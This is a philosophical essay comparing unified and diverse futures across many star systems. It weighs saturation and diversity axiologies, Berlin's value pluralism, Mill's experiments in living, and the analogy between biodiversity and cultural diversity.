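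Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's post about the draft, objected that the Repugnant Conclusion also needs enormous populations before it looks bad. If cases with enormous populations count against total utilitarianism, he argued, they should count against the Saturation View too. He added that, on that view, the value of what we do would depend on whether remote aliens have had similar experiences, which we will probably never know.

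How far the worry applies depends on how many others there are and how similar they are to us. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) estimates the size of the population that our choices leave unaffected. It counts only mammals that lived after the extinction of the dinosaurs, and gives less weight to those with shorter lives and fewer cortical neurons, but still finds a population over a thousand times the size of humanity today. Most of those animals' lives were nothing like human lives. But if the basic units are experiences such as warmth or relief from hunger, as MacAskill prefers, some of the animals' experiences may lie close to ours in the landscape.

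An infinite universe makes the difficulty worse. If every possible kind of experience already occurs infinitely often, then on the simplest version of the theory, nothing anyone does changes the value of the world. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that murder would then make no difference. MacAskill, who had already recognized the problem, leans towards a version in which one more good life still improves the world by an infinitely small amount, which is enough to break ties.

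### Very bad worlds

MacAskill regards the treatment of suffering as the strongest argument against his theory. If bad experiences also saturate, each new instance of a familiar kind of suffering adds less to the badness of the world. In the toy model, if a world has 60 units of suffering in one edge type and no happiness, adding 6 more units of the same suffering makes it worse by only 0.045. Adding 0.06 units of happiness in an edge type makes it better by 0.059. Doing both would therefore improve the world, even though it creates a hundred times as much suffering as happiness. He calls this problem "cheap suffering".

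MacAskill could let suffering add up without limit and keep the ceiling on happiness. But then a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a minute risk of a vast number of lives slightly worse than nothing. This is fanaticism again, now about avoiding harm. He argues that any theory with a lower limit on value faces this kind of problem if we choose by expected value, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. His preferred response is to set the limit so low that additional suffering counts for little only in astronomically bad worlds. This makes the problem less likely to arise but does not remove it.

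Livermore counts only the diversity of good experiences and gives suffering the same weight whether it is rare or common. If rarity also made bad experiences valuable, an unusual form of misery could be better than a common form of happiness. On his view, more people suffering is always worse, even if they all lead the same life. Because he sets no limit on total value, further suffering never comes to count for almost nothing, but his view is open to fanaticism.

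MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one in which everybody suffers the worst of them. This intuition is easier to doubt than the preference for varied happiness. If variety among goods mattered for its own sake, we might expect variety among evils to matter just as clearly. Livermore could answer that diversity is something good experiences can have more or less of, and that there is no reason for suffering to share it.

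### A map made to fit the answers

Nobody has discovered a landscape of experiences that could be used to test the theory. MacAskill acknowledges this and says the types and distances can be treated as mathematical devices for producing a plausible ranking. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, for example, he has to assume that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the landscape. He defends this assumption partly by saying that a world containing only such experiences would clearly be missing something important.

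Paolo Lammens, another commenter on Forethought's post, called the assumption ad hoc. Barely good lives might come in more varieties than excellent ones. MacAskill also argues that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, never occur in a barely good form, while few seem to occur only in that form. This is reasonable for single experiences but not for whole lives, because a life can include ecstasy and agony that almost cancel out, leaving it barely worth living but as varied as any other.

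For this reason, among others, he prefers to count experiences instead of lives. Counting lives would also mean favouring people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones, as in Livermore's medicine case. But if experiences are counted, a huge population of those up-and-down lives can be better than a smaller one of steady happiness. MacAskill does not find this repugnant. A later commenter on Forethought's post argues that the view leads to an even worse conclusion, because there may be no limit to how many complex and distinct experiences such lives could contain.

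Similarly, one newsletter reader asked why value should have a ceiling rather than rise ever more slowly without limit, as a logarithm does. Variety would still matter, but the Repugnant Conclusion would return with larger numbers. A preference for variety is therefore a reason to think that value rises more and more slowly, but the only reason to add a ceiling is to avoid conclusions like the Repugnant Conclusion.

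Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that a theorist who draws the map and adjusts the distances to fit his own intuitions will get the results he wants. This alone does not refute the theory, since much of moral philosophy works by adjusting principles to judgements about cases. The theory can still help people who already think variety matters make their view precise, but a map drawn to give variety a role gives doubters no independent reason to change their minds.

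### Varied experiences and varied values

Neither theory gives value directly to a variety of value systems. When Livermore discusses threatened cultures, he says that losing a language, a religion or a worldview means losing a way of experiencing the world, so the culture matters because of what its members experience. If two star systems kept the same farms and schools for different reasons, the difference in their highest values would add diversity only to the extent that it made life feel different.

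The choice of units also affects whether differences between civilizations count. Livermore imagines three people who have three experiences each. In one world, all three have the same set. In the other, the same nine experiences are distributed unevenly, so that no two people have the same life. Diversity is equal if we compare experiences, but only the second world has any if we compare lives. He notes that the people could instead be towns. They could also be civilizations, in which case a world where each specialized would be more diverse than one where each offered everything. But Livermore settles on individual lives and MacAskill leans towards experiences. With either unit, one large civilization could have as much diversity as ten separate ones.

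A single value system might supply more variety of experience than several would. Suppose that one civilization's highest aim is to fill the landscape with good experiences. It could found monastery worlds, trading ports and colonies of mountaineers, and keep track of which kinds of experience were still missing. Independent civilizations with different values might all discover the same intense pleasure and devote themselves to it. If eight of them each put 7.5 units into the same edge type, their universe scores 5.45 in the toy model. A planner with the same resources could get 7.71 by assigning each civilization a different type.

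Some experiences may be hard to plan in this way. A monk who believes his vow pleases God has a different experience from one who knows he is there to complete a collection. MacAskill defines an experience's type partly by what it is about, so the two could lie far apart in the landscape. To include the first monk's experience, the planners would have to let some people sincerely hold values that the planners reject. They would then have a reason to preserve different value systems, but only as a means to different experiences.

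Even the case for varied experiences may be weak at the scale of 100 star systems. MacAskill suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get more than halfway to the ceiling on the value of one type of experience. Below such numbers, his theory ranks worlds almost exactly by total welfare, so it would put Unified above Federated. A lower threshold would strengthen the case for Federated, but it would also make distant duplicates matter in more of people's choices.

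## Berlin's plural values and Mill's experiments in living

Comparing Unified with Federated by their totals assumes that a single number can record how well each star system is doing. Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century historian of ideas, rejected that assumption. He defended value pluralism, the view that there are several basic goods, that some of them conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he wrote that assuming such a scale exists treats moral decisions as something that could be worked out on a slide rule. On his view, the totals leave out which goods the people of each future enjoy and which they gave up to get them.

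### Goods that conflict

Berlin thought that some true values conflict, so no society can contain them all. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he called the notion of a whole in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent". Total liberty for wolves means death for lambs, so a society that protects the weak has to limit the freedom of the strong. Someone committed to rigorous justice has to refuse some pleas for mercy. More wealth or better technology would not end such conflicts, because they arise from what the values are. Many earlier philosophers had assumed that a perfect society could contain all true values. Berlin thought this belief had helped tyrants to justify mass killing, since almost any sacrifice can seem worth making for a perfect society.

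Berlin said that reading Machiavelli first made him doubt that all true values are compatible. Machiavelli thought a strong republic like ancient Rome needed proud and ruthless citizens, and that people who practised Christian humility and forgiveness could not sustain one. Berlin concluded that both ideals could be genuine even though no society could live fully by both.

Berlin denied that his pluralism made him a relativist. In a passage reproduced in *Berlin on Pluralism* (Shunya's Notes, 2007), he refuses to treat a choice between kindness and concentration camps like a choice between coffee with milk and coffee without. He says that people can pursue only a finite number of values while remaining recognizably human, perhaps 26 or 74 or 122, and that anyone can understand what it would be like to pursue one she doesn't share. The political theorist George Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy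 of History*, finds two limits in Berlin's work. The "human horizon" includes every aim that people can understand as human, while a narrower core contains the values that all or most societies endorse. Human sacrifice is inside the horizon but arguably outside the core, so a pluralist can understand a civilization that practises it and still condemn it.

In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) accept that values can be incommensurable, in the sense that they have no common currency and no general rule settles every conflict between them. Their example is justice and loyalty. Crowder adds that a trial judge has good reason to put justice first, and a parent at her child's football match has good reason to put loyalty first. Neither value always takes priority, but the choice isn't therefore a matter of taste, since reasonable people can discuss each case and may agree about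 it.

### From many goods to many civilizations

Berlin's essays suggest the following argument for having many civilizations:

1. There are many basic goods, and none of them is merely a means to another or an amount of it.
2. Some of these goods conflict, so no society can fully realize them all.
3. No general ranking settles which goods every society should put first.
4. Civilizations that put different goods first can therefore realize a wider range of goods between them than any one of them could alone.
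5. Other things being equal, it is better for a wider range of basic goods to exist.
6. Therefore, other things being equal, a future whose civilizations put different goods first is better than one in which all of them put the same goods first.

The first three premises state Berlin's pluralism. A monist can answer that the conflicts Berlin describes are mistakes people have not yet corrected. Crowder admits that no argument conclusively rules this out, but he considers pluralism a safe bet because more than two thousand years of Western philosophy have produced no convincing formula for resolving the conflicts. The bet is less safe for the distant future, when people will have had far longer to look for such a formula. Berlin allowed that his ideal might be the late fruit of a declining capitalist civilization, and that later generations might barely understand it.

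The word "fully" in the second premise matters. Tutor de Ureta (2019), in *Incompatibility, Incommensurability, and Rationality in Value Pluralism*, takes Berlin to mean that people cannot fully achieve two incompatible ends together but can compromise between them. One civilization could therefore have some liberty, equality, justice and mercy. To get the fourth premise, we have to assume that a good counts towards the range only when a society realizes it to a high degree, as a world of monasteries might realize contemplation.

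Pluralism doesn't imply the fifth premise. Suppose that the goods of a monastery world and those of a world of trading ports are incommensurable. Neither world is better, and they aren't exactly equal, because a slightly better monastery world still wouldn't be better than the trading world. Now compare two monastery worlds with a pair that has one of each. The pairs differ only in that a trading world has replaced a monastery world, and we have assumed that this is no improvement. To call the mixed pair better, we have to add a claim that Berlin's pluralism doesn't contain, either that a second monastery world is worth less because the first exists, as Hurka might say, or that unlike goods are worth more together, as Brentano held.

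Even someone who accepts the fifth premise values a range of goods, and values having many civilizations as a means to it. An eleventh civilization with strange customs and morality would add nothing to the range unless it realized a good the other ten neglected.

### Attempts to supply the missing premise

Bernard Williams, Berlin's friend and co-author, came close to asserting the fifth premise in his introduction to a collection of Berlin's essays. He argued that the more a society devotes itself to a single value, the more genuine values it neglects or suppresses, and that to that extent having more of them must be better. On his view, a society with no place for a genuine value is missing something even if it chose well. A monist can say that the right choice secures as much as possible of the one thing that matters and so leaves nothing to regret.

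The loss may be real, but that doesn't show that the missing good ought to exist somewhere else. A man who marries may miss the freedom of single life, but he needn't think the world would be better with more bachelors. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon pointed out that valuing something often doesn't mean wanting there to be more of it. Someone who values friendship stands by her friends, and she would misunderstand friendship if she set out to increase the number of friendships in the world. Similarly, a person could honour mercy by being merciful, without wishing for a civilization devoted to it.

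Crowder develops Williams's remark into a longer argument. He thinks that taking pluralism seriously means taking the full range of basic values seriously, and so downgrading a value only for good reason. He concludes that pluralists should support a political framework that lets people pursue as many of these values as possible, and he thinks liberal rights do this best. But a society can leave a value unrealized without downgrading it. If no society can realize every value, as pluralists insist, each has a good reason to leave some out. Crowder needs the further claim that somebody should take up the values that others leave out.

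Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, notes that ethics is full of tragic dilemmas that often have no decisively best answer. He infers that people should be free to differ within the bounds of reasonable disagreement. That removes one reason to want everyone to agree, but a world where everyone happened to settle on the same reasonable answer could be just as good. Schwitzgebel does think moral diversity is good for its own sake, but he appeals to intuition and doesn't claim to have proved it.

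Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), relied instead on personal autonomy, which he argued requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. In one of his examples, a man trapped for life in a pit with enough food lacks autonomy because he can choose only such things as when to eat or sleep. The options also have to differ in kind, since a choice among hundreds of identical houses is hardly a choice. Raz's argument makes variety valuable to the people who can choose from it, so it gives no reason to want another way of life in a star system that nobody can visit.

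In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), William Galston argued that if no single ranking of goods is right for everyone, a state cannot justify forcing one on its people. This creates a strong presumption in favor of letting individuals and groups live by their own values, provided that people can leave their groups. On this view, an authority would be wrong to create Unified by suppressing nine ways of life. But the presumption would not count against ten peoples coming to share one way of life without pressure, although just as much variety would disappear.

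John Gray accepts pluralism but denies that it favours liberal societies. If liberty is one good among many, a society that puts order or piety first may be as legitimate as one that puts liberty first. According to Crowder, Gray thinks pluralists can defend liberalism only where the local culture already supports it. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), Gray recommended that different regimes seek terms for living together in peace. His proposal would protect a wide variety of regimes, but for the sake of peace, so he could accept a less varied world that was equally peaceful.

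Crowder was once more sceptical. In 1994 he considered whether diversity, one of six candidate values, might connect pluralism to liberalism, and he rejected the connection. He objected, among other things, that on the pluralist's own account each such value is only one among others. Berlin and Williams replied that a pluralist can consistently stress the importance of variety as long as she doesn't claim that it overrides everything else. Their reply shows that a pluralist may value variety, but not that she must. Robert Talisse has since argued that no political conclusion follows from pluralism, because it is a claim about what values are like and not about what anyone should do. Such a conclusion would have to enter through the fifth premise, which people seem to accept for the same reasons that led earlier writers to believe in plenitude.

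### Mill on individuality and experiment

In Chapter III of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defends variety in how people live without assuming that there is more than one basic good. He argues that people should be free to act on their opinions at their own risk, provided they do not harm others. He claims both that individuality, meaning a person's development of her own character and way of living, is part of well-being, and that different "experiments of living" show which ways of life are good. These two claims have different consequences for civilizations.

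To support the claim about well-being, Mill imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers. He thinks exchanging human beings for them would be a considerable loss, because what people are like matters as well as what they do. Someone who follows a custom merely because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice in judging or wanting what is best. Others might keep her on a good path, but Mill asks what her comparative worth as a human being would be.

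Freedom of this kind produces variety because people differ. Mill says a way of life has to fit a person as boots do, and that people, like plants, cannot all thrive in one climate. But people could think for themselves, all choose similar lives, and still develop their characters as Mill wishes. A welfarist can also fully accept his claim about individuality. If individuality makes a person's life go better, the welfare figure for her star system should already include that benefit.

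Mill's claim about experiments in living makes variety useful for a limited time. He calls diversity a good "until mankind are much more capable" of seeing every side of the truth. He wants to give uncustomary things the freest possible scope so that people can learn which of them deserve to become customs, and he expects only a few people's experiments to improve on established practice. When everyone copies a successful experiment, variety decreases. Some variety could still remain after the experiments are over, because people might learn from them that different people need different lives.

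Near the end of the chapter, Mill urges his readers to see that differences are good even when some seem to be for the worse. This is as close as he comes to valuing diversity for its own sake. But he then warns that once life is nearly uniform, people soon become unable to conceive of anything else. On that reading, even differences that look like mistakes are worth keeping because they help people imagine alternatives.

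### Mill's life as an experiment

Anderson (1991) explains in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* how experience could refute a theory of the good. Schliesser (2024) reports in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* that her model case is Mill's own life. Mill's father educated him according to the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that equal amounts of pleasure are equally good whatever their source. Mill recalls in his *Autobiography* that at twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realized that he would not, and fell into a long depression. Wordsworth's poetry later helped him recover by reviving feelings that his education had neglected.

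Anderson reads Mill's crisis as evidence against Bentham's theory. Few people can have been trained in that theory more thoroughly than Mill, yet the training left him with no wish to go on, and the theory could not explain why poetry helped him. A theory that ranked beauty and nobility above the amount of pleasure could explain both the crisis and the recovery.

A follower of Bentham could blame Mill's depression on overwork or a severe father, or argue that a theory may be true even if people who live by it are unhappy. Mill himself still believed that happiness was the test of conduct, but decided that people find it by aiming at something else. For Anderson, people must be able to live by a theory of the good and use it to understand themselves, so Mill's inability to do this with Bentham's theory counts against it. Someone who thinks a theory of the good only has to be right about which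 lives are better will find this objection weaker.

Schliesser remarks on how first-personal this idea of an experiment is. Mill both lived by the theory and judged the outcome, and no outsider could have done this for him.

### From persons to civilizations

Mill applied his argument to nations as well as to individuals. He credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths". He wrote that its individuals, classes and nations differed greatly, and that although each would have liked to force the others onto its own path, such attempts rarely had lasting success. He contrasted Europe with China, which he thought had stood still for thousands of years because its people were all alike. This is poor history, since the Chinese invented printing, gunpowder and paper money during the period he describes as stationary. Europe might also owe its progress to causes other than its diversity, and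 the effects of these causes are hard to separate with only one Europe to study.

Mill's argument about individuality extends less easily to civilizations. The experimenters he defends choose their way of life and try it at their own risk, but nobody chooses the civilization they are born into. Rulers who want to test whether a society can flourish on strict obedience have to impose it on other people, including children. A civilization can also be very different from its neighbours without allowing any differences among its members. If everyone in ten civilizations followed inherited custom without question, the civilizations could still differ greatly from one another, but on Mill's account none of those people would have made a choice.

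This doesn't make Unified any better, because its people did not choose it either and would have nowhere else to go. For Mill's purposes, it matters more whether people can choose differently later. The adults who joined New Harmony, a cooperative community the reformer Robert Owen founded in Indiana in 1825, could leave when they fell out, and the experiment collapsed within about two years. Galston thinks real freedom to leave requires more than permission. People must also know about other ways of life, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and have the skills to live somewhere else. Even someone who meets all these conditions would die on the way if the nearest alternative is a hundred years' travel away.

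Some experiments need a whole society. One person can give up money, but she cannot find out alone what it is like to live where nobody uses it. The results of such an experiment are harder to interpret than those of Mill's experiments in living. If a civilization without money declined, the cause might be its economy, its climate or its neighbours, and members who had never known anything else might say they were content. Crowder, in *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, accepts that community is a substantial value in itself, but thinks pluralists should be prepared to question traditions and respect other values too, including personal autonomy. Before protecting a civilization's customs, a pluralist of his kind would consider how they affected members who wanted to live differently.

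### Whether one tolerant civilization would be enough

Mill gives little reason to prefer ten civilizations to a single free one. Under liberty, he writes, there are as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals. By that count, one tolerant civilization of a trillion people could have a trillion centres, while ten despotisms might have only ten. But Mill, following Wilhelm von Humboldt, held that human development requires "variety of situations" as well as freedom, and he thought this variety was disappearing from England as education, trade, travel and public opinion made people's circumstances more alike. If all 100 star systems had the same schools and news, their people could end up much the same even if nobody had forbidden them to differ.

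The conflicts Berlin describes put a firmer limit on what one society can contain. People of different religions can live on the same street, but they cannot live under both a strictly egalitarian tax law and a permissive one. A court that spares a repentant murderer cannot also give him the full punishment required by strict justice. Federated could still contain most of the plurality Berlin describes if its central authority let each of the ten peoples set its own taxes and sentences, because each could then resolve these conflicts differently.

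Some ways of life would change even under a tolerant authority. Monks who know they can leave for a trading port at any time live differently from monks who have never heard of one. The Roman ideal that Berlin found in Machiavelli also included conquest, which no authority that keeps the peace could permit. Anyone who accepts the fifth premise and counts martial glory as a basic good must regard its absence from Federated as a loss, and as some reason to prefer Competing. A pluralist need not give that reason much weight. Berlin thought that a people's liberty to live as it chooses must be weighed against happiness, security and public order, so he could admit that something of value is lost when conquest ends and still choose peace.

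## Arguments from endangered species and endangered cultures

Pluralism alone gives no reason to think that a wider range of goods is better than a narrower one, but many people already value the variety of plant and animal species for its own sake. They want pandas and rhinoceroses to survive whether or not anyone has a use for them. If they are right, the same reasoning might extend to human cultures, and then to the civilizations of the distant future.

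### How intrinsic value entered conservation

Calls for an ethic of this kind are older than the word "biodiversity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1974 report of a meeting whose participants wanted people to see biotic diversity as "a value in itself" but also linked it to human survival. The biologist Michael Soulé separated these two ideas in *What Is Conservation Biology?* (1985), which helped found the field. He set out four value judgements, which he called normative postulates: the diversity of organisms is good, ecological complexity is good, evolution is good, and biotic diversity has intrinsic value whatever its usefulness. He inferred from the first that the untimely extinction of species is bad, but he did not object to natural extinctions, which he saw as part of evolution. Soulé did not try to prove his postulates. He wrote that nobody could test or prove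 the first one, and supported it mainly by observing that people seem to enjoy variety.

Seven years later, governments put the idea into a treaty. The preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) opens with "Conscious of the intrinsic value of biological diversity" and then lists other values, including economic, scientific and aesthetic ones. According to Baum and Owe, every member state of the United Nations except the United States has ratified it. *In defence of biodiversity* (Burch-Brown and Archer, 2017) quotes the treaty's definition of biological diversity as variability among living organisms, including differences within species, between species and between ecosystems. Taken literally, the preamble therefore attributes intrinsic value to variability itself, not to any particular creature. The governments did not explain why variability has this value or how much of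 anything else should be given up for it. Their agreement shows that the phrase was widely acceptable, but it does not show that the phrase is true.

In 2001, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity. Its first article says that, as a source of exchange, innovation and creativity, cultural diversity is "as necessary for humankind ...". This values diversity for what it does, which is a weaker claim than the Convention's claim about intrinsic value. The article also doesn't explain what nature needs biodiversity for, or why humankind should be like nature in this respect. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, remarks that United Nations declarations contain no philosophical argument. He also notes a practical connection between the two kinds of diversity, since the Convention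 protects traditional practices that use plants and animals sustainably. But even if a forest's species depend on the people who look after it, it doesn't follow that cultures are like species.

The argument that these texts suggest has to be put together from outside them:

1. The diversity of species has intrinsic value.
2. Cultures resemble species in whatever gives the diversity of species its value.
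3. Therefore, the diversity of cultures has intrinsic value.
4. Future civilizations resemble present cultures in the same respects.
5. Therefore, the diversity of future civilizations has intrinsic value.

### A weaker kind of intrinsic value

Philosophers disagree about whether the variety of species can have intrinsic value. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, traces part of the disagreement to different meanings of the term. Some philosophers reserve intrinsic value for beings with moral standing, whose interests we must take into account. This excludes the variety in a forest, which has no interests. Others use the term in the strict sense that Korsgaard distinguished and take it to be objective, which puts off anyone who doubts that values exist independently of the people who hold them.

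Morrow defends a weaker notion, weak intrinsic value, which something has if it is valuable, or people value it, for reasons other than its uses and effects. Things without interests can have it, including paintings and properties such as variety. She points out that biodiversity is beautiful, complex and hard to replace, and that many people sincerely value it for its own sake. She thinks that unless someone shows this attitude is objectionable, it would be unfair to leave it out of public decisions that take account of other contested values. She adds that wrongly treating something as valuable is usually a less serious moral mistake than wrongly treating it as worthless.

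This is a reasonable way to think about nature reserves, where overvaluing variety mostly wastes money and causes inconvenience. In the choice between Federated and Unified, preserving variety means giving up 20 units of welfare, so a mistake in either direction would be a moral one. Morrow's appeal to fairness also supports values that oppose diversity. If millions of people sincerely wanted every civilization to share one faith, their wish would count too, unless someone could show what was wrong with it. Weak intrinsic value may also be slight. Morrow herself says that if an art museum catches fire, we should save the people before the paintings.

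Her argument makes the first premise easier to accept, but partly by counting the fact that people value biodiversity. To extend it to cultures, we would need to know whether people value cultural diversity for the same reasons.

### Why cultures may not be like species

Heyd thinks the reasons for preserving species and cultures differ. People who would leave nature untouched often feel awe at something that took an immense time to develop without human help. That can hardly be a reason to preserve languages and customs, which human beings made and may let die. The corresponding attitude towards a culture is respect for the effort and hopes of the people who built it. No such effort produced species, so respect of this kind gives no reason to protect them. Heyd concludes that the analogy would work only if nature and culture both developed towards a purpose, or if neither did. Most people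 believe that evolution has no purpose but that human history is at least partly the result of choice.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Nobody designed the grammar of French, which emerged over centuries from the habits of its speakers. Heyd himself says that cultures are not designed experiments and that in this respect they evolve more like species. So a person could feel awe at an ancient language much as she does at a coral reef. Still, his objection shows that the reasons for valuing species do not automatically apply to cultures, and a defender of cultural diversity who appeals to respect is no longer arguing from biology.

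The analogy is also weak because species and cultures are usually defended for different reasons. Conservationists want pandas to continue as a species, but few would argue that an individual panda has a right to live as its ancestors did. People usually defend a culture for the sake of its members, who can value it, change it or leave it. Those members' interest in preserving it may not last beyond a generation. Heyd's example is the Yiddish newspapers that served Jewish immigrants to America. The immigrants' children grew up reading English, and it is hard to say that they would have been better off with a Yiddish press. According to *Multiculturalism*, a collection of essays on the politics of recognition, Jürgen Habermas objects that preserving cultures like endangered species takes away their vitality and their members' freedom to reject them.

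Heyd's most general objection is that choosing which differences to count is already a value judgement, as when shoppers compare a supermarket that has more kinds of soup with one that has more brands. For the same reason, he denies that a society or a habitat has a best amount of diversity apart from some purpose the diversity serves. If he is right, we can't discover which differences are valuable by measuring the diversity of two futures. But someone who already values the difference between a contemplative society and a commercial one, for example, can still think it better for both to exist, though she needs a separate argument that this difference is valuable.

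### One loss among many

The philosopher Elliott Sober raised a different problem in *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986). As Baum and Owe explain it, if only diversity mattered, losing a few species from a world with a great many would be a small loss. Some environmentalists consider every extinction much worse than that. A summary published by Oxford University Press lists other explanations that Sober found inadequate, including the chance that an obscure species will turn out to be useful. Sober called this the argument from ignorance, but Attfield replies in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance* (2011) that it is an argument from probability. If Attfield is right, a species' possible uses give us a reason to save it, though an instrumental one.

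Sober preferred to compare species with works of art. According to Heyd, Sober thought that both are unique, become more valuable when rare, belong in their original setting, and have no value apart from human appreciation. The comparison can explain why the loss of a single species matters. Someone who loves painting may grieve when one Vermeer burns, even though the world still has more paintings than she could look at.

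Levy (2002) applied Sober's objection to cultures with a thought experiment that Baum and Owe describe. An "assimilation machine" painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the dominant culture. Inuit, for example, might become English-speaking Western liberals. They may well be better off with the majority's advantages, but the loss of their culture still seems bad. Levy concludes that in a world with many cultures, the intrinsic value of cultural diversity is not enough to explain why the loss seems bad.

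The machine's users gain and nobody loses, so anyone who still regrets the result has to reject the Pareto principle. Baum and Owe find Levy's argument plausible, but reply that it shows only that diversity is not the sole reason to value a culture. Diversity could still have some intrinsic value.

The share of our regret that it could explain depends on how many cultures there are. Suppose the nine additional ways of life in Federated are worth 27 units, or 3 each. If the machine absorbed one people and raised its ten systems from 9.8 to 10 each, the gain of 2 units would be smaller than the loss of 3. If the same 27 units were spread evenly over nine thousand additional cultures, losing one would mean losing only 0.003 units. Sober's objection is therefore strong for a planet with millions of species and thousands of languages, but weaker for a future with only ten civilizations.

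The people who enter the machine belong to a disadvantaged minority, so some of the regret may also come from a suspicion that they are willing because of how the majority has treated them. Heyd observes that it is often hard to tell whether a culture is declining from within or giving way to outside pressure. He thinks guilt over past injustice usually motivates policies to support minority cultures, and that something similar explains the special care people take of the eagles, elephants and buffalo they nearly wiped out. To test the value of diversity alone, we would have to imagine a machine used by a prosperous people whom nobody had ever wronged.

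### Mourning a particular thing

On the Free Range Podcast, the philosopher Ronald Sandler discusses an imaginary bird, the smigeon, that has the same capacities as a pigeon. If killing the smigeons is worse than killing pigeons, the suffering and deaths of individual birds cannot be the reason. One explanation he considers is that the world would lose some of its diversity. He develops this explanation by adding that each species is a distinctive form of life, with its own genetic history and way of going about the world. But these are separate reasons, because a distinctive form of life could be worth keeping even if the world already had many others. In *Duties to Endangered Species*, Holmes Rolston likewise holds that the value at risk belongs to species themselves, and argues that if they have objective value, humans ought not to destroy them without an overriding justification.

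The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the most general account of this attitude in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). Cohen was a socialist, and the conservatism he defended was a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. He held that we have reason to keep such a thing even when we could replace it with something slightly better. A town with a fine old bridge, for instance, would have some reason to refuse a slightly better one. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value would treat the old bridge as replaceable by any better one, and Cohen thought that this misunderstands what it is to value something. He accepted that a large enough improvement can justify a loss, and his bias does not protect injustice or anything else that is bad.

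Cohen's view explains what Sober found puzzling. When a species or a culture dies out, a particular valuable thing is lost, however many others remain. The view also explains why we might grieve for one of two nearly identical civilizations, even though its death would hardly reduce diversity.

Other cases are harder for Cohen's view. Morrow points out that when a species vanishes from one place but survives elsewhere, something still seems wrong with the place it left. She takes this as a reason to consider the value of diversity as well as the value of each species. A follower of Cohen could answer that the place itself, such as a wood that used to have nightingales, was a particular thing worth keeping as it was. Heyd notes that by one scientific estimate 99.9 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, and that we don't regret the extinction of the dinosaurs. Someone who values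 diversity can say that many new kinds of animal followed them. Cohen's view seems to imply that their extinction was a real loss, though nobody was there to prevent it.

### Saving old kinds and inventing new ones

A change to Levy's machine separates the two explanations. Suppose the machine instead turns the Inuit into members of a newly invented culture, as unlike all the others as their own was. They are willing, and their lives go just as well. The world's diversity has not changed, because it has the same number of cultures as before, with the same shares of the population and the same degree of difference between them. Someone who valued only diversity would have no reason to regret this, but Cohen's conservative would regret it as much as the original case. Most people troubled by the first machine would probably be troubled by this one too, which suggests that much of their objection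 is to the loss of a particular culture.

Diversity can also increase without any loss. If a group founds an eleventh way of life and leaves the other ten alone, someone who values diversity has the same kind of reason to welcome it as to save an old one. Cohen's principle gives no reason to found it, though someone who accepts the principle could have other reasons to do so.

In *Save the planet* (2014), the philosopher Carlos Santana proposes that conservationists drop the concept of biodiversity and aim directly at whatever is valuable in each case. Much of what people value in nature, such as the abundance of common birds, is not diversity, and some forms of diversity are not valuable. As Burch-Brown and Archer present his argument against biodiversity as a goal, anyone who really valued diversity would want to engineer as many new species as possible, or add as many kinds of fish as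 possible to a lake. Donald Maier, another sceptic, prefers the ideal of leaving nature alone and worries that a concern for biodiversity turns nature into something to manage.

Burch-Brown and Archer reply that biodiversity can be one valuable thing among several, just as self-respect is only one part of a good life, though a person without it lacks something important. They also argue, much as Scanlon did about friendship, that people can respect and protect the variety of life without wanting to maximize it.

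This defeats the claim that diversity is worthless unless we should maximize it. But if variety makes the world better, the first engineered species still adds something, even if a thousand would be too many. Burch-Brown and Archer could say that we should protect variety, not produce it. That would bring them close to Cohen, because the variety they want protected already exists.

Boldt (2013), whose work Baum and Owe discuss, finds that whether we should create new species with biotechnology, as well as protect existing ones, depends on why we value biodiversity. Awe gives us reason to protect existing species but not to create new ones. A sense of kinship among living things could support either. Baum and Owe object that neither awe nor kinship is a reason to value diversity in itself, since awe depends on an observer and many diverse things have no kinship with one another.

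People already create new kinds of organisms without intending to. In the Nautilus interview *Is the Modern Mass Extinction Overrated*, the biologist Chris Thomas mentions a hybrid plant that lives only in York and a new fly that evolved on apple trees introduced to North America. He estimates very roughly that humans might double the number of species on Earth over the next million years. If so, someone who cared only about the number of species could regard today's extinctions as a temporary setback. Someone who also cared about how different species are would be less content, because a new hybrid has more close living relatives than a rhinoceros. People can also increase local diversity immediately, as when they add a farming system to a desert, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Environmental Ethics*. Those who would rather keep the desert as it is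 must value something other than its diversity.

### Civilizations with no past

People planning to settle 100 empty star systems have no civilizations there to save. Neither of the attitudes Heyd describes applies to the future civilizations, because they have not developed over ages, which might inspire awe, and no one has worked to build them, which might earn respect. If awe or respect gives existing diversity its value, the fourth premise of the argument from analogy is false. Cohen's principle doesn't apply to these civilizations either. The founders would have to appeal to the value of variety itself, or to its benefits, to justify establishing ten ways of life rather than one.

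Settlers would, however, bring languages, religions and customs from Earth. If Unified meant abandoning nine of the ten traditions they brought, Cohen's conservative would have a reason to object. That reason might weaken over time, because a tradition that changed for a hundred thousand years could have so little in common with its original form that continuing it no longer preserved what people had valued.

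Once the civilizations exist, the two views agree about some choices and disagree about others. This comparison assumes that every civilization involved is good and that welfare stays the same.

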